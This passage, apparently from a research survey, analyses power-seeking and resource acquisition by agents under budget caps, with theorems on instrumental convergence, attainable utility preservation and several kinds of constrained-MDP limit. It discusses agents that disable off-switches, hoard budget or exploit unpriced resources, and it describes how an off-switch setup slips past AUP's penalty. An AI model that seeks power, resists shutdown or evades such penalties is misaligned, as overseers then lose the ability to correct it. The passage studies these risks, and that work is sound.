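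In their second theorem, let u be the most value the agent can get from all other regions without new resources from this one. If a cheap lunch in this region supplies what the agent needs for a plan worth more than u elsewhere, and doesn't take resources away from that plan, then every optimal strategy gathers resources in this region. A third theorem allows the agent to care about the region. If the region's best and worst final states differ in value by Δ for the agent, the conclusion still holds when the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ.

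"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it, to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible but places no value on the bits in region h. Suppose the agent starts with no energy, h has three bits, and one other region has three bits that are all 0. Without burning any bits in h, the agent can burn one 0 to flip another and finish with a single 1. If it burns all three bits in h, it can finish with three 1s (derived here from the paper's rules).

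Valuing the bits in h would protect only some of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent would then leave at most one bit in h at 0 and burn the rest or set them to 1. It might burn a 1 in a region it values if the energy lets it set a bit to 1 somewhere it values more.

An imposed cap differs because the budget can't grow. If budget is the only resource, no action returns more budget than it uses, so there are no cheap lunches and none of the three theorems applies. They become relevant again when something is left unpriced. In the depot example, fetching the keys is a free lunch if we treat the keys as a resource and the depot as a region to which the agent is indifferent. With no budget, u is the reward of the free room, so by the second theorem the agent goes to the depot whenever another room has a higher reward. With one unit of budget, u is already the reward of the best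 room, so the theorem places no requirement on the agent (all derived here).

Unlike the 2021 results, which concern majorities within orbits, each of these theorems applies to any particular utility function that satisfies its conditions, so whether it covers most goals depends on how often those conditions hold. According to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, the result is that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, as long as those resources are worth more than those used to extract them.

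In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney objects that the result relies on substantial assumptions about how regions change and how using resources produces new resources. He thinks this limits its support for claims about a wide range of situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves describe the model as very simple. For example, it treats the agent as separate from its environment, so it can represent the agent's destruction only crudely.

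They think the conditions are likely to hold for Earth if the agent is powerful enough. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and an agent that didn't care about people would need a reason to leave that energy alone. Thorstad doubts that an agent will pursue resources just because they are useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the third theorem's terms, he has a large Δ, but the theorem doesn't determine how large Δ would be for an artificial agent.

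### Charging for changes in what the agent can do

Spending records miss the depot because they don't measure options. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an attempt to measure them directly. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) designed it in *Conservative Agency* to limit the damage an agent does when its reward function is slightly wrong. They considered constrained MDPs but didn't want to assume that a designer could specify all the relevant constraints.

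Besides its main reward function R, an AUP agent has a list of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward that the agent could get under Rᵢ if it took action a in s and then did its best for Rᵢ. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

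To see how this would apply to the depot, suppose the agent has no budget and can wait in the hall, γ is 0.9, and each of five auxiliary functions gives 1 in a different room and 0 everywhere else. The table gives the penalty divided by the scale (derived here).

| Situation | Walk to the depot | Enter the free room |
|---|---|---|
| The depot stays open | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| The depot closes if the agent waits | 4.00 | 0.11 |

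If waiting would close the depot, walking there preserves the agent's access to four rooms, so AUP penalises the move heavily. If the depot stays open, the agent could get the keys one step later anyway, so fetching them now barely changes what it can achieve. AUP then penalises entering the free room more, because doing so rules out the other four. AUP penalises changes in the agent's options relative to waiting, not having many options. It can detect a resource missing from the accounts, but it will hardly discourage the agent from using one that is always available.

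Turner and colleagues describe a related weakness involving an off-switch. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. It can wait one step and still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately looks like a small change. With an auxiliary function that rewards staying on, the penalty for disabling it immediately is 1, compared with 1/(1 − γ) if the alternative were immediate shutdown. They address this by comparing the effects over several steps of doing nothing, which works for the switch because the agent shuts down while it waits. An open depot is still there however long the agent waits, so the same method doesn't work for it (derived here).

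Experiments with attainable utility preservation (AUP) used five small grid worlds in which agents had to complete a task without causing a side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. The version of AUP that looked several steps ahead achieved the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learning agent failed in three. AUP's auxiliary reward functions were random, and as few as five were enough.

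The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the auxiliary values. An agent penalised only for losses still disabled the off-switch, because staying on raised those values. Similarly, a rule against losing options would allow the agent to take the keys from the depot, because taking them adds options.

According to Turner's thesis, AUP later worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, with little overhead and no loss of performance on the intended task. The thesis also recasts the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its real objective only after the agent has begun to act. Turner developed the power-seeking theorems during this work on side effects, and says the thesis offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts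 λ while the agent runs, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### When the objective leaves something out

A resource can also be missing from the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who cares about L attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but a shared constraint rules out unlimited amounts of all of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

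By their first theorem, if the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could lower a missing attribute further, which would loosen the constraint and let it raise an attribute that its objective includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four levels, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best outcome sets all four to 5, for a utility of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 for each of these and zero for the others, for a utility of about 14.1 (both figures derived here).

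This is worse than 20 but not catastrophic, because zero is a fairly harmless minimum. The second theorem concerns much lower minimums. Suppose a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than any given standard. If the objective omits even one attribute that can fall far enough, optimising it eventually pushes utility below that standard, however the agent optimises and whichever attributes the designer included.

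An incomplete price list has a similar effect on a capped agent, which will use an unpriced resource whenever that helps. But using the depot does no damage unless the keys run out or somebody else needs them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harm occurs because a shared constraint lets the agent gain by reducing something the person values. A cost function doesn't link the agent's gain to anyone's loss, so to predict harm from an unpriced resource we also need to know who else depends on it.

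*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) restates the general concern. It describes objective functions as proxies and treats the gap between proxy and true objective as one of three axes of misalignment. The other two are about information and whose interests count.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, both of which have counterparts for budgets. The first is to have the agent leave every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, so that improving the objective also improves real utility. But they point out that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect, and it is similarly hard to price every resource in advance. The second is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that if the revisions are frequent enough and the agent doesn't waste resources, utility rises until the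 most important attributes matter equally at the margin.

A developer could revise prices in the same way, adding a charge for each unpriced resource the agent turns out to use. If there were ten depots, each with keys to all five rooms, an agent with no budget could still reach every room after the developer had priced nine of the depots (derived here).

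## Expected, discounted and refillable budgets

Most of the results so far require a cap that no run may exceed and a budget that never grows. Research on constrained agents often uses other kinds of limit, and the results change with the limit. The following example, derived here, allows a direct comparison. An agent starts in a hall, where it can wait without using any budget. Entering room x also uses no budget, but entering room y or room z uses 2 units. The agent then stays in the room it entered, using no more budget. The hall gives no reward, the rooms' rewards are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and the agent maximises average reward.

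If the limit is a hard cap of 1 unit, the agent can enter only x, so its POWER is 1/2. With a hard cap of 2 units, it could enter any room, and its POWER would be 3/4.

### Limits on expected cost

The usual constrained MDP limits the average cost over the runs a policy could produce, so a single run may exceed the limit. With an expected limit of 1, the agent in the hall can toss a fair coin to choose between x and y. This incurs a cost of 2 half the time, for an average of 1. The agent can do the same with z in place of y. Every lottery within the limit is a mixture of three options: x for certain, half x and half y, and half x and half z.

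An agent that ranks x highest enters x. Every other agent tosses the coin for a chance at the better of y and z. So randomising is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions, and the agent's POWER is 5/8. An overseer who compared each run's cost with the limit would find that a third of runs exceed it, even though every agent complies with the constraint (all derived here).

The expected limit also removes most of the symmetry that the power-seeking theorems use. Only two of the six permutations of the three rooms preserve this set of options: leaving every room in place, and swapping y with z. Swapping x with y, for example, turns "half x, half z" into "half y, half z", which costs 2 on average and so exceeds the limit. With a hard cap of 2, all six permutations would preserve the agent's options.

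The copy lemma implies that the lottery for y and the lottery for z tie. It doesn't cover comparisons between either lottery and x, because no swap turns a certain outcome into a coin toss. A direct count shows that a coin toss beats x for four of the six members of every orbit with three distinct room rewards (derived here).

Suppose z costs 4 units instead of 2. The agent can then have y with probability 1/2 or z with probability 1/4, and otherwise it gets x. It prefers the lottery for z to the lottery for y only if z's advantage over x is more than twice y's. With uniform rewards, the lottery for y is optimal for 5/12 of reward functions, x for 1/3 and the lottery for z for 1/4. With exponential rewards, y's share falls to 7/18 and z's rises to 5/18. In every orbit, the lottery for y is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the lottery for z, whereas under a hard cap of 4, y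 and z would tie (all derived here). In this example, a room's price determines how often the agent can have it under an expected limit, but only whether the agent can have it under a hard cap.

Randomising matters because the 2021 theorems assume deterministic policies. In an ordinary MDP the agent can do just as well with a deterministic policy, but here a deterministic agent could only enter x. However, an optimal agent needs to randomise only a little. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run average cost never needs to randomise in more than K states, provided that every deterministic policy has a single recurrent set of states. For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that some optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step, and that the number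 of constraints limits how much it randomises before then.

### Choosing the next budget

*Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu) introduced budgeted MDPs, in which policies and values depend on the available budget. It shows that the optimal value never falls as the budget grows and is concave in the budget, so the shadow price never rises. The value is concave because an agent can choose at random between the best policy for a small budget and the best policy for a large one. In the three-room example, expected budgets of 0, 1 and 2 give POWER of 1/2, 5/8 and 3/4. Hard caps of the same sizes give 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4, so under hard caps the second unit is worth more than the first (derived here).

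*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended budgeted MDPs to continuous states and unknown environments. Its state is (s, β), where β is the expected future cost that the agent may still incur. The agent chooses an action and a budget for the next step, (a, β_a), and the environment moves to (s′, β_a). The expected future costs of the pairs the agent chooses must average at most β, but the cost it actually incurs is not subtracted from its budget. In the hall, an agent with β = 1 could wait one step and give itself a budget of 2 with probability 1/2 and a budget of 0 otherwise (derived here, without discounting).

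To find the best choice, Carrara and colleagues plot the expected cost and expected reward of every pair and take the upper edge of the convex hull. If β lies between the costs C₁ and C₂ of two neighbouring points on that edge, the agent mixes the two. It picks the more expensive one with probability

(β − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁).

For a free room, a room that costs 2 and a limit of 1, this is 1/2, the same fair coin as before.

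This enlarged model isn't a finite MDP of the kind the theorems need, because β ranges over an interval and the constraint still applies at every step. Carrara and colleagues prove that the updating step in their solution method isn't a contraction if the agent has at least two actions, so repeating it may not converge to a single answer, although it did converge in their experiments. The copy argument still works for lotteries, since it applies to any set of visit distributions. But a swap that preserves transitions without preserving how much budget each action uses can push an option over the limit.

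Under an expected limit, units that the agent doesn't spend in one run become available in others. Sootla and colleagues saw this in their double-pendulum task, where two standard methods for average constraints learned to prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost stayed within the limit, but costs varied widely, and some runs resembled those of an agent trained with no constraint. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* describes a similar problem when developers train one agent on many budgets. If they pool the constraints, the agent can exceed tight budgets and compensate by underspending generous ones, so the paper sets a separate constraint for each budget.

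An agent with an ordinary expected limit often doesn't need to see its balance. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, show that it can need to when it must meet the limit under the worst of several possible environments. Their example requires a total of at least 1 unit of safety. The agent passes through one of two states by chance, one giving 1 unit of reward and the other 1 unit of safety, and at the last step it chooses which of the two to collect. If it knows how much safety it still needs, it can collect whichever is missing and finish every run with 1 of each. Otherwise, it can guarantee an expected reward of at most 1 − ρ, where ρ is the most that the true probabilities may differ from the estimated ones. The difference disappears as ρ goes to zero.

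A limit on expected total cost, without discounting, still prevents endless spending when costs are whole numbers. If the expected total is finite, the total is finite with probability 1, so the agent eventually stops spending (derived here). Many constrained MDPs discount costs, which allows spending to continue forever.

### Discounted costs

When costs are discounted, a unit spent t steps from now counts as only γ^t units against the limit. Here γ is the discount rate for costs, which Sootla and colleagues allow to differ from the one for rewards. Even if every run must stay within the limit, subtracting costs from the balance no longer gives the right remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues derive the update

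b′ = (b − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ restates the balance in units of the next step, when each unit of cost counts for less after discounting to the start of the run. Without this division, the agent would also have to track the time. The paper's experiments use a discount rate of 1 for its own method, which reduces the update to subtraction.

With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 10, an agent that spends 1 unit has (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 units at the next step, so it can spend 1 unit at every step indefinitely. In general, a budget of b can sustain spending of (1 − γ)b per step. Brahmanage and Kumar use c_max/(1 − γ) as the largest budget worth considering, where c_max is the most that a single step can use. An agent with that budget can always take any action, so if no action uses more than 1 unit, a discounted limit of 10 at γ = 0.9 never restricts the agent.

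Unspent budget grows by about 11 percent per step. In the three-room example, an agent that starts with 1 unit and waits seven steps has 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09 units, and can enter any room. Its POWER is 3/4, and all six permutations preserve its long-run options. For 2/3 of reward functions, the best room is y or z, and the agent has to save up to enter it. If the agent also discounts rewards at 0.9, waiting is worthwhile for only about 32 percent of reward functions (all derived here).

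The claim that long-run behaviour uses no budget fails for discounted limits. An agent that can wait at zero cost can start with any positive budget, let it grow to c_max/(1 − γ), and then act without restriction for ever. If it also loses nothing by the delay, its long-run options are the same as with no limit (derived here). Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) likewise note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that an agent can keep its discounted cost within a limit and still exceed the matching limit on its long-run average. If the discount rate for costs also goes to 1, however, the cost per step that a fixed budget can sustain falls to zero, and in the limit the budget update becomes that of a hard cap.

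The set of balances is also infinite, because repeatedly dividing by γ keeps producing new ones. Ignoring balances above c_max/(1 − γ) can still leave infinitely many below it. Brahmanage and Kumar divide the range of budgets into a finite grid and solve the resulting MDP.

But a coarse grid can change the answer. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the model rounds every balance down to a whole unit, so that the agent never exceeds the true limit. A balance of 5 should grow to 5.56, but the model rounds it back to 5. No balance below 9 ever grows, so an agent that starts with 5 units can make only five payments of 1 unit. Without rounding, it could pay 1 unit every second step for ever. With a grid of tenths of a unit, only balances below 0.9 fail to grow. These figures are all derived here. A theorem applied to the rounded model may therefore imply that long-run behaviour is free when that result is due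 only to the rounding.

When the limit is on expected discounted cost and outcomes involve chance, Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update. Let V(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost that the agent can achieve from s, and let Q(s, a) be the lowest it can achieve after taking a in s. The new balance is

b′ = V(s′) + (b − Q(s, a))/γ.

The agent receives enough to cover the lowest expected cost from the state it reaches, plus any slack it had. Suppose an action is free but leads with equal probability to a state with no further costs or to one where V is 2. With γ = 0.9, Q is 0.9. An agent with a budget of exactly 0.9 then has 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, whereas the exact update would give it 1 in either state, which is too little in the second (derived here). Under this update, a high balance may just mean that the agent was unlucky. The method can also be stricter than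 the original constraint, although in the researchers' grid world it lost only a little reward when transitions were random.

### Budgets that actions can refill

Spending is irreversible only while nothing can refill the budget. *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the same condition for resources in general. In *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023), an action can have a negative cost, which restores budget. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) also allows negative costs, and it requires that doing nothing guarantee some replenishment of every resource so that an agent can recover after running out.

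When actions can earn budget, budget is an ordinary resource, and an agent has the same reason to seek top-ups as to seek the keys in the depot. Suppose the agent in the hall has 1 unit and can do a job that earns 1 more. If it can never spend more than it holds, it must do the job to get its best outcome under the 2/3 of reward functions that rank y or z highest. The job would also count as one of Benson-Tilsen and Soares' "cheap lunches" (derived here). Unlike the keys, a top-up appears in the accounts, so an overseer can at least see it.

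In a consumption MDP, the agent can refill its budget to capacity at reload states, such as charging points, and must never run out. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, show that finding a strategy that keeps returning to a set of goal states with probability 1 takes polynomial time. Planning under a hard cap is harder, but it also requires the strategy to maximise a reward. Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, describe strategies in which the agent goes to a reload state when it has too little left to continue safely, refills and returns to its task.

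An agent can keep spending forever only if refills keep up with costs. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (2021) gives an example in which an agent follows a loop with no reload state. Its budget falls from 10 to 5, 4 and 2 before it runs out, and no finite capacity would let it follow the loop forever.

Suppose an agent can stay in room x without using its budget, or stay in room y, where every action uses 1 unit. A charging point one step from y refills the budget to 10 but gives no reward, and moving there uses no budget. Under a hard cap, an agent that maximises average reward ignores y. With the charging point, it can repeatedly spend ten steps in y and one step charging. This beats staying in x if y's reward is more than 1.1 times x's, which holds for 5/11 of reward functions when both rewards are uniformly distributed. Agents with those reward functions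 keep returning to the charging point for ever (derived here).

Saving is less valuable when the agent can refill its budget. If it can always refill and return to the same place with at least as much budget as before, then at γ = 1 it gains nothing from holding more than it needs to reach the next refill (derived here). If the balance also has a maximum, the enlarged model has finitely many states, and the theorems apply to it. Without a maximum, the balance can grow without limit, and the model has infinitely many states.

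### Budgets that renew each period

Many budgets refill on a schedule, whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent in the hall gets 1 unit each month. If unspent units expire, it never has the 2 units it needs for y or z, and its POWER stays at 1/2. If they carry over, it can save for one month and then enter any room, so its POWER rises to 3/4 and saving is necessary for 2/3 of reward functions (derived here).

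Some carry-over rules cap the balance. In *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2024), the cap is B_max, and the agent loses any refill above it, along with whatever remains at the end of a sequence of rounds. If B_max were 1 in the monthly example, carry-over would be useless, because the agent could never hold 2 units. When a refill is due, an agent already at the cap has a reason to spend, like an agent whose budget is about to expire, because the unit it would lose has a shadow price of zero.

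Unlimited carry-over can lead an agent to build up a large balance even if it has no desire for money. Suppose its goals concern only the offers it sees. It gets 1 unit each month and sees two offers a month, each costing 1 unit, with values drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. If unspent units expire, it can average at most 0.625 in value per month. If they carry over, it can accept every offer above 0.5 whenever it has a unit, which raises its long-run average to 0.75, the highest possible. On average it then accepts as many offers as it receives units, but random runs of bad offers leave it with a growing reserve. After 10,000 months, its expected balance is about 56 units (all results derived here).

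A budget that renews each period without carry-over still gives a finite MDP if the state also records the time left in the period. With carry-over, the MDP is finite only if the accumulated budget is capped. In both cases, spending can continue forever.

### Limits on the long-run average

A long-run average limit lets the agent use its budget at a fixed rate indefinitely. Suppose each step in room y uses 2 units, each step in room x uses none, and the average may not exceed 1 unit per step. If the agent can move freely between the rooms, it can alternate, and every run meets the limit. If it can't leave a room, it can choose one by tossing a coin at the start. The average over all runs is still 1 unit per step, but the half of the runs that stay in y average 2 and exceed the limit (derived here). The long-run visit distribution is half x and half y in both cases, so a theorem that uses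 only these distributions gives the same result for both.

Yu and colleagues add a balance to the state for a problem of this kind. At each step, a function g gives a number between −1 and 1, and the long-run average of these numbers must be at least zero. The balance z starts at zero and changes at each step to z − g, rounded to the nearest grid point. A positive z means the agent has violated the constraint on net so far, and a negative z is a surplus that can offset later violations. This balance can move in both directions, unlike the remaining budget under a hard cap.

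They also adjust the reward, from r to

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the next balance. The function Φ is zero when z is zero or negative, then rises slowly at first and eventually in a straight line. An action that increases an existing violation therefore incurs a penalty, and one that reduces it earns a bonus. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for the last, so the adjusted total is the original reward minus Φ of the final balance. A surplus earns no bonus of its own. It matters only because the agent can use it up before later violations count.

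The grid is finite for a fixed number of steps T, but becomes larger and finer as T grows. It can have up to 4T^(3/2) + 1 points, or about 23 million for the 32,000 steps in the paper's experiment (calculated here from the paper's formula). The algorithm must learn the environment's transition probabilities as it runs. With high probability, both its total violation and its loss of reward relative to the best policy within the constraint grow no faster than about √T. The average violation per step therefore goes to zero, but the total can keep growing, so the constraint isn't a hard cap.

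A finite surplus is worth nothing to an agent that maximises long-run average reward. A surplus of 100 units can offset 100 units of violation only once, which doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps (derived here). Over a fixed number of steps, the surplus can still be worth having because the agent can use it before the end.

The table compares the caps for budget-blind reward functions, assuming whole-number costs and free waiting. The entries are derived here, except those that follow from the models above.

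| Kind of cap | Is the enlarged model a finite MDP? | Does saved budget have value? | Can spending continue for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on total cost | Yes | Only if it can still buy something useful | No |
| Expected total cost | No, because the constraint remains and the agent may need to randomise | Yes, because other runs can use it | No, with probability 1 |
| Discounted cost on every run | Usually only after rounding | Yes, and it grows by a factor of 1/γ per step | Yes |
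| Refillable through actions | Yes, if there is a maximum balance | Yes, especially for reaching the next refill | Yes, if refills cover the costs |
| Renewing, without carry-over | Yes, if the state records the time left in the period | Only until the period ends | Yes |
| Renewing, with carry-over | Yes, if there is a maximum balance and the state records the time left | Yes, up to any maximum | Yes |
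| Long-run average cost | Only for a fixed number of steps, with rounding | Over a fixed number of steps, but not in the long run | Yes, at a limited average rate |

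## Agents that are not optimal, including trained ones

So far the agent has always found the best plan for its goal, however long the search. Real agents make mistakes, settle for a plan that is good enough, or try a few ideas and keep the best one. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli proved that the majority results hold for many agents like these, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice. Some simple spending rules don't meet this condition, and an agent that has to manage a budget may well follow one of them.

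### Retargetable procedures

Take any procedure that receives a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives a probability f(X | θ) that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X. Say that θ favours A over B if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ). The procedure is retargetable from A to B with n permutations if, in every orbit, we can choose φ₁, …, φₙ so that the following holds for every member θ that favours A:

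- Each permuted parameter φᵢ·θ favours B.
- Each permuted parameter is still one that the procedure accepts.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members that favour A.

By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then has at least n times as many members that favour B as members that favour A. To prove this, suppose k members of an orbit favour A. The permutation φ₁ maps them to k different members that favour B, because a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. Each of the other permutations produces another k, and the last condition rules out overlaps, so at least nk members favour B. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours B or is indifferent.

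An agent's decision procedure can be retargetable even if the agent isn't clever and has no reward function. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, θ is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man walks into the ghost only if θ is 1. The procedure is retargetable because swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers makes him avoid the ghost. A procedure that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing θ has no effect.

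### Rules that look only at expected utility

Theorem A.13 identifies a large family of retargetable procedures. Let C be the set of all the agent's options, where an option is a vector of outcome probabilities or a visit distribution. The theorem covers any rule whose choice from C depends only on the options' expected utilities, not on their labels. If B contains n copies of A, and each of the n swaps between A and a copy maps C onto itself, then every orbit has at least n times as many members for which the rule favours B as members for which it favours A.

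Turner and Tadepalli list several rules of this kind:

- A Boltzmann agent picks an option with expected utility u with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more random.
- A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold.
- A best-of-k agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
- An anti-rational agent picks the option with the lowest expected utility.

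In the Pac-Man example with utilities 10, 5 and 0, a Boltzmann agent at T = 1 picks the best outcome with probability 0.993. Like an optimal agent, it favours staying alive under four of the six orderings. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks each of the two better outcomes with equal probability. It favours staying alive under the two orderings in which death is worth 0, and is equally likely to live or die under the other four.

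Each swap must map C onto itself because a satisficer's chance of picking an option depends on how many other options are acceptable. If a swap changes C, the satisficer may pick the copy of an option with a different probability than the original, and the counting argument can then fail.

### What a cap does to the symmetry

The results under this heading are our own derivations. We can apply the theorem under a hard cap by defining each option as the long-run share of time spent in each place, summed over balances so that rewards don't depend on the balance. Suppose the agent settles in one room and can enter any room within its budget with certainty. Each room within budget is then one option. The cap reduces the number of these rooms, but swapping any two that remain leaves the set of options unchanged, so every such swap meets the theorem's condition.

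In the two-door example with 3 or more units, the five rooms within reach on the right contain two copies of the pair on the left. Every rule the theorem covers therefore favours going right, or is indifferent, on at least 2/3 of each orbit. With 1 or 2 units, the left side contains two copies of the one room within reach on the right, so every such rule favours going left, or is indifferent, on at least 2/3 of each orbit.

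The same symmetry implies that if a covered rule always ends up choosing one of m rooms, the agent enters each room with probability 1/m on average over the orbit. Swapping the rewards of two rooms swaps the agent's chances of entering them but only reorders the orbit, so both rooms have the same average chance. With 3 units, the average probability of going right is 5/7, whether the agent maximises reward, minimises it or picks a room at random. An optimal agent reaches this average by going right with certainty under 5/7 of reward functions with distinct rewards, while a nearly random agent goes right with probability close to 5/7 under all of them.

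Discounting usually breaks the condition, because a swap then has to carry over the whole route and its timing. Suppose each door opens onto a landing that the agent must cross, and the agent stays in the first room it enters. Exchanging a left-hand room for a right-hand one means exchanging the landings too, but that would attach five rooms to the left landing, which doesn't match the agent's actual options. The 2/3 guarantee also fails. As γ goes to 0, an optimal agent picks the landing with the higher reward, so it goes right under only half of reward functions. At γ = 0.5, with independent uniform rewards, it goes right under about 63 percent.

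Differences in how much budget actions use can have this effect even if both sides have the same layout. Consider again the two wings with one free room and one 2-unit room each, where only the right-hand door uses a unit. With 1 unit or 3, swapping the wings preserves the agent's options. With 2 units, it doesn't, because the agent can enter the 2-unit room on the left but not the one on the right. Theorem A.13 then doesn't apply to a discounting agent.

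Some rules don't need the condition, though. A Boltzmann agent's chance of entering a wing is proportional to the sum of exp(u/T) over the options in that wing. The left-hand wing contains a copy of every option on the right, so the argument behind the copy lemma works for these sums too. Ties aside, the agent is still more likely to enter the left-hand wing for at least half of every orbit.

### When the number of plans matters

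The number of plans that lead to the same room doesn't affect an optimal agent's choices, but it may affect those of other agents. This brings back a problem that budget-blind rewards seemed to have solved.

In the unit example with a budget in cents, one plan (paying) leads to room x and 101 lead to room y. Suppose the agent draws ten times at random from the 102 plans, with replacement, and carries out the best plan it drew. Even if x is far better than y, the agent has only about a 9 percent chance of drawing the paying plan and entering x. If it drew rooms instead of plans, it would have a 99.9 percent chance of considering x (derived here).

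A Boltzmann agent has the same bias. At T = 0.1 and with uniform budget-blind rewards, an agent that chooses among plans is more likely to save than to pay under about 86 percent of reward functions. The figure is 50 percent if the agent chooses among rooms (both derived here).

The best-of-ten agent misses x because its search rarely comes up with the one plan that leads there. It has no use for the money, though an overseer might mistake its behavior for hoarding. To predict what a suboptimal agent will do with a budget, we therefore need to know both its goals and how it comes up with plans.

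### Rules that depend on price

Permuting rewards doesn't change prices, so a rule that takes prices into account can fall outside both theorems. An agent that always takes the cheapest action goes left in the two-door example under every reward function and at every budget, so no permutation of rewards can retarget it.

Less extreme rules can also reverse the majority. The table gives the probability that the agent goes right in the two-door example when room rewards are independent and identically distributed (derived here). In the penalty row, rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent maximises the reward of its final room minus 0.1 per unit of budget spent. In the next row, each room is acceptable to the agent with probability 1/2. The agent takes the acceptable room that requires the least budget, and goes left if no room is acceptable.

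| Rule | 1 or 2 units | 3 or more units |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule that looks only at the rooms' rewards | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| Best room after a penalty of 0.1 per unit | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Cheapest acceptable room | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Cheapest action | 0 | 0 |

All the price-sensitive agents in the table prefer the left-hand door at every budget. Raising the budget cap from 2 units to 3 makes the first two more likely to spend, but it doesn't change which door the majority prefers, whereas it does for agents that consider only rewards.

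A preference that never reduces the agent's reward can still affect whether it tends to spend or save. Suppose the agent always goes to a best room and, if several tie, picks the one that uses the fewest units. When all rewards differ, it behaves like any other optimal agent. Now suppose it has 3 units, and exactly two of the seven rooms are worth 1 while the others are worth 0, which gives 21 possible reward functions. The agent goes right under the 10 functions that put both good rooms on the right, and left under the 11 that put at least one on the left. If it broke ties at random, it would go right under 10 functions, go left under 1, and be equally likely to go either way under the other 10. The preference for using fewer units therefore changes a 10-to-1 majority for spending into an 11-to-10 majority for saving (derived here).

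This kind of case is realistic because many tasks are either completed or not, so several plans often earn the maximum reward. Any tendency the agent has to economise then determines which of them it chooses.

### Training as a decision procedure

For a trained agent, Turner and Tadepalli treat the training process as the procedure. It takes a reward function and produces a probability distribution over trained policies, so whether it is retargetable depends on how well it learns. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and no assignment of values to the game's items can change that. Changing those values probably can redirect Go-Explore, a later algorithm built for exploration. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that trained agents will therefore show stronger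 power-seeking tendencies.

A cap during training similarly limits exploration (derived here). An agent that trains in the two-door environment with 2 units never enters the four rooms that require more than 2, so their rewards can't influence what it learns. If the developer later gives it 3 units, it may still act as if it had 2. The 5/7 count may therefore not describe it, since that count assumes an agent that knows about all seven rooms.

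Some training methods approach optimal behaviour. Mguni and colleagues train one policy to decide whether to act and another to decide which action to take. They show that their method learns the optimal value function and respects the budget with probability 1. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if one procedure converges to another that has a majority tendency, the first will usually show that tendency after a finite time. This is easy to prove for a single orbit without ties, because the orbit is finite and each strict preference in the limit holds permanently from some finite time onward (derived here). In orbits with ties, a partly trained agent can favour either option, and a slight sensitivity to cost may determine which.

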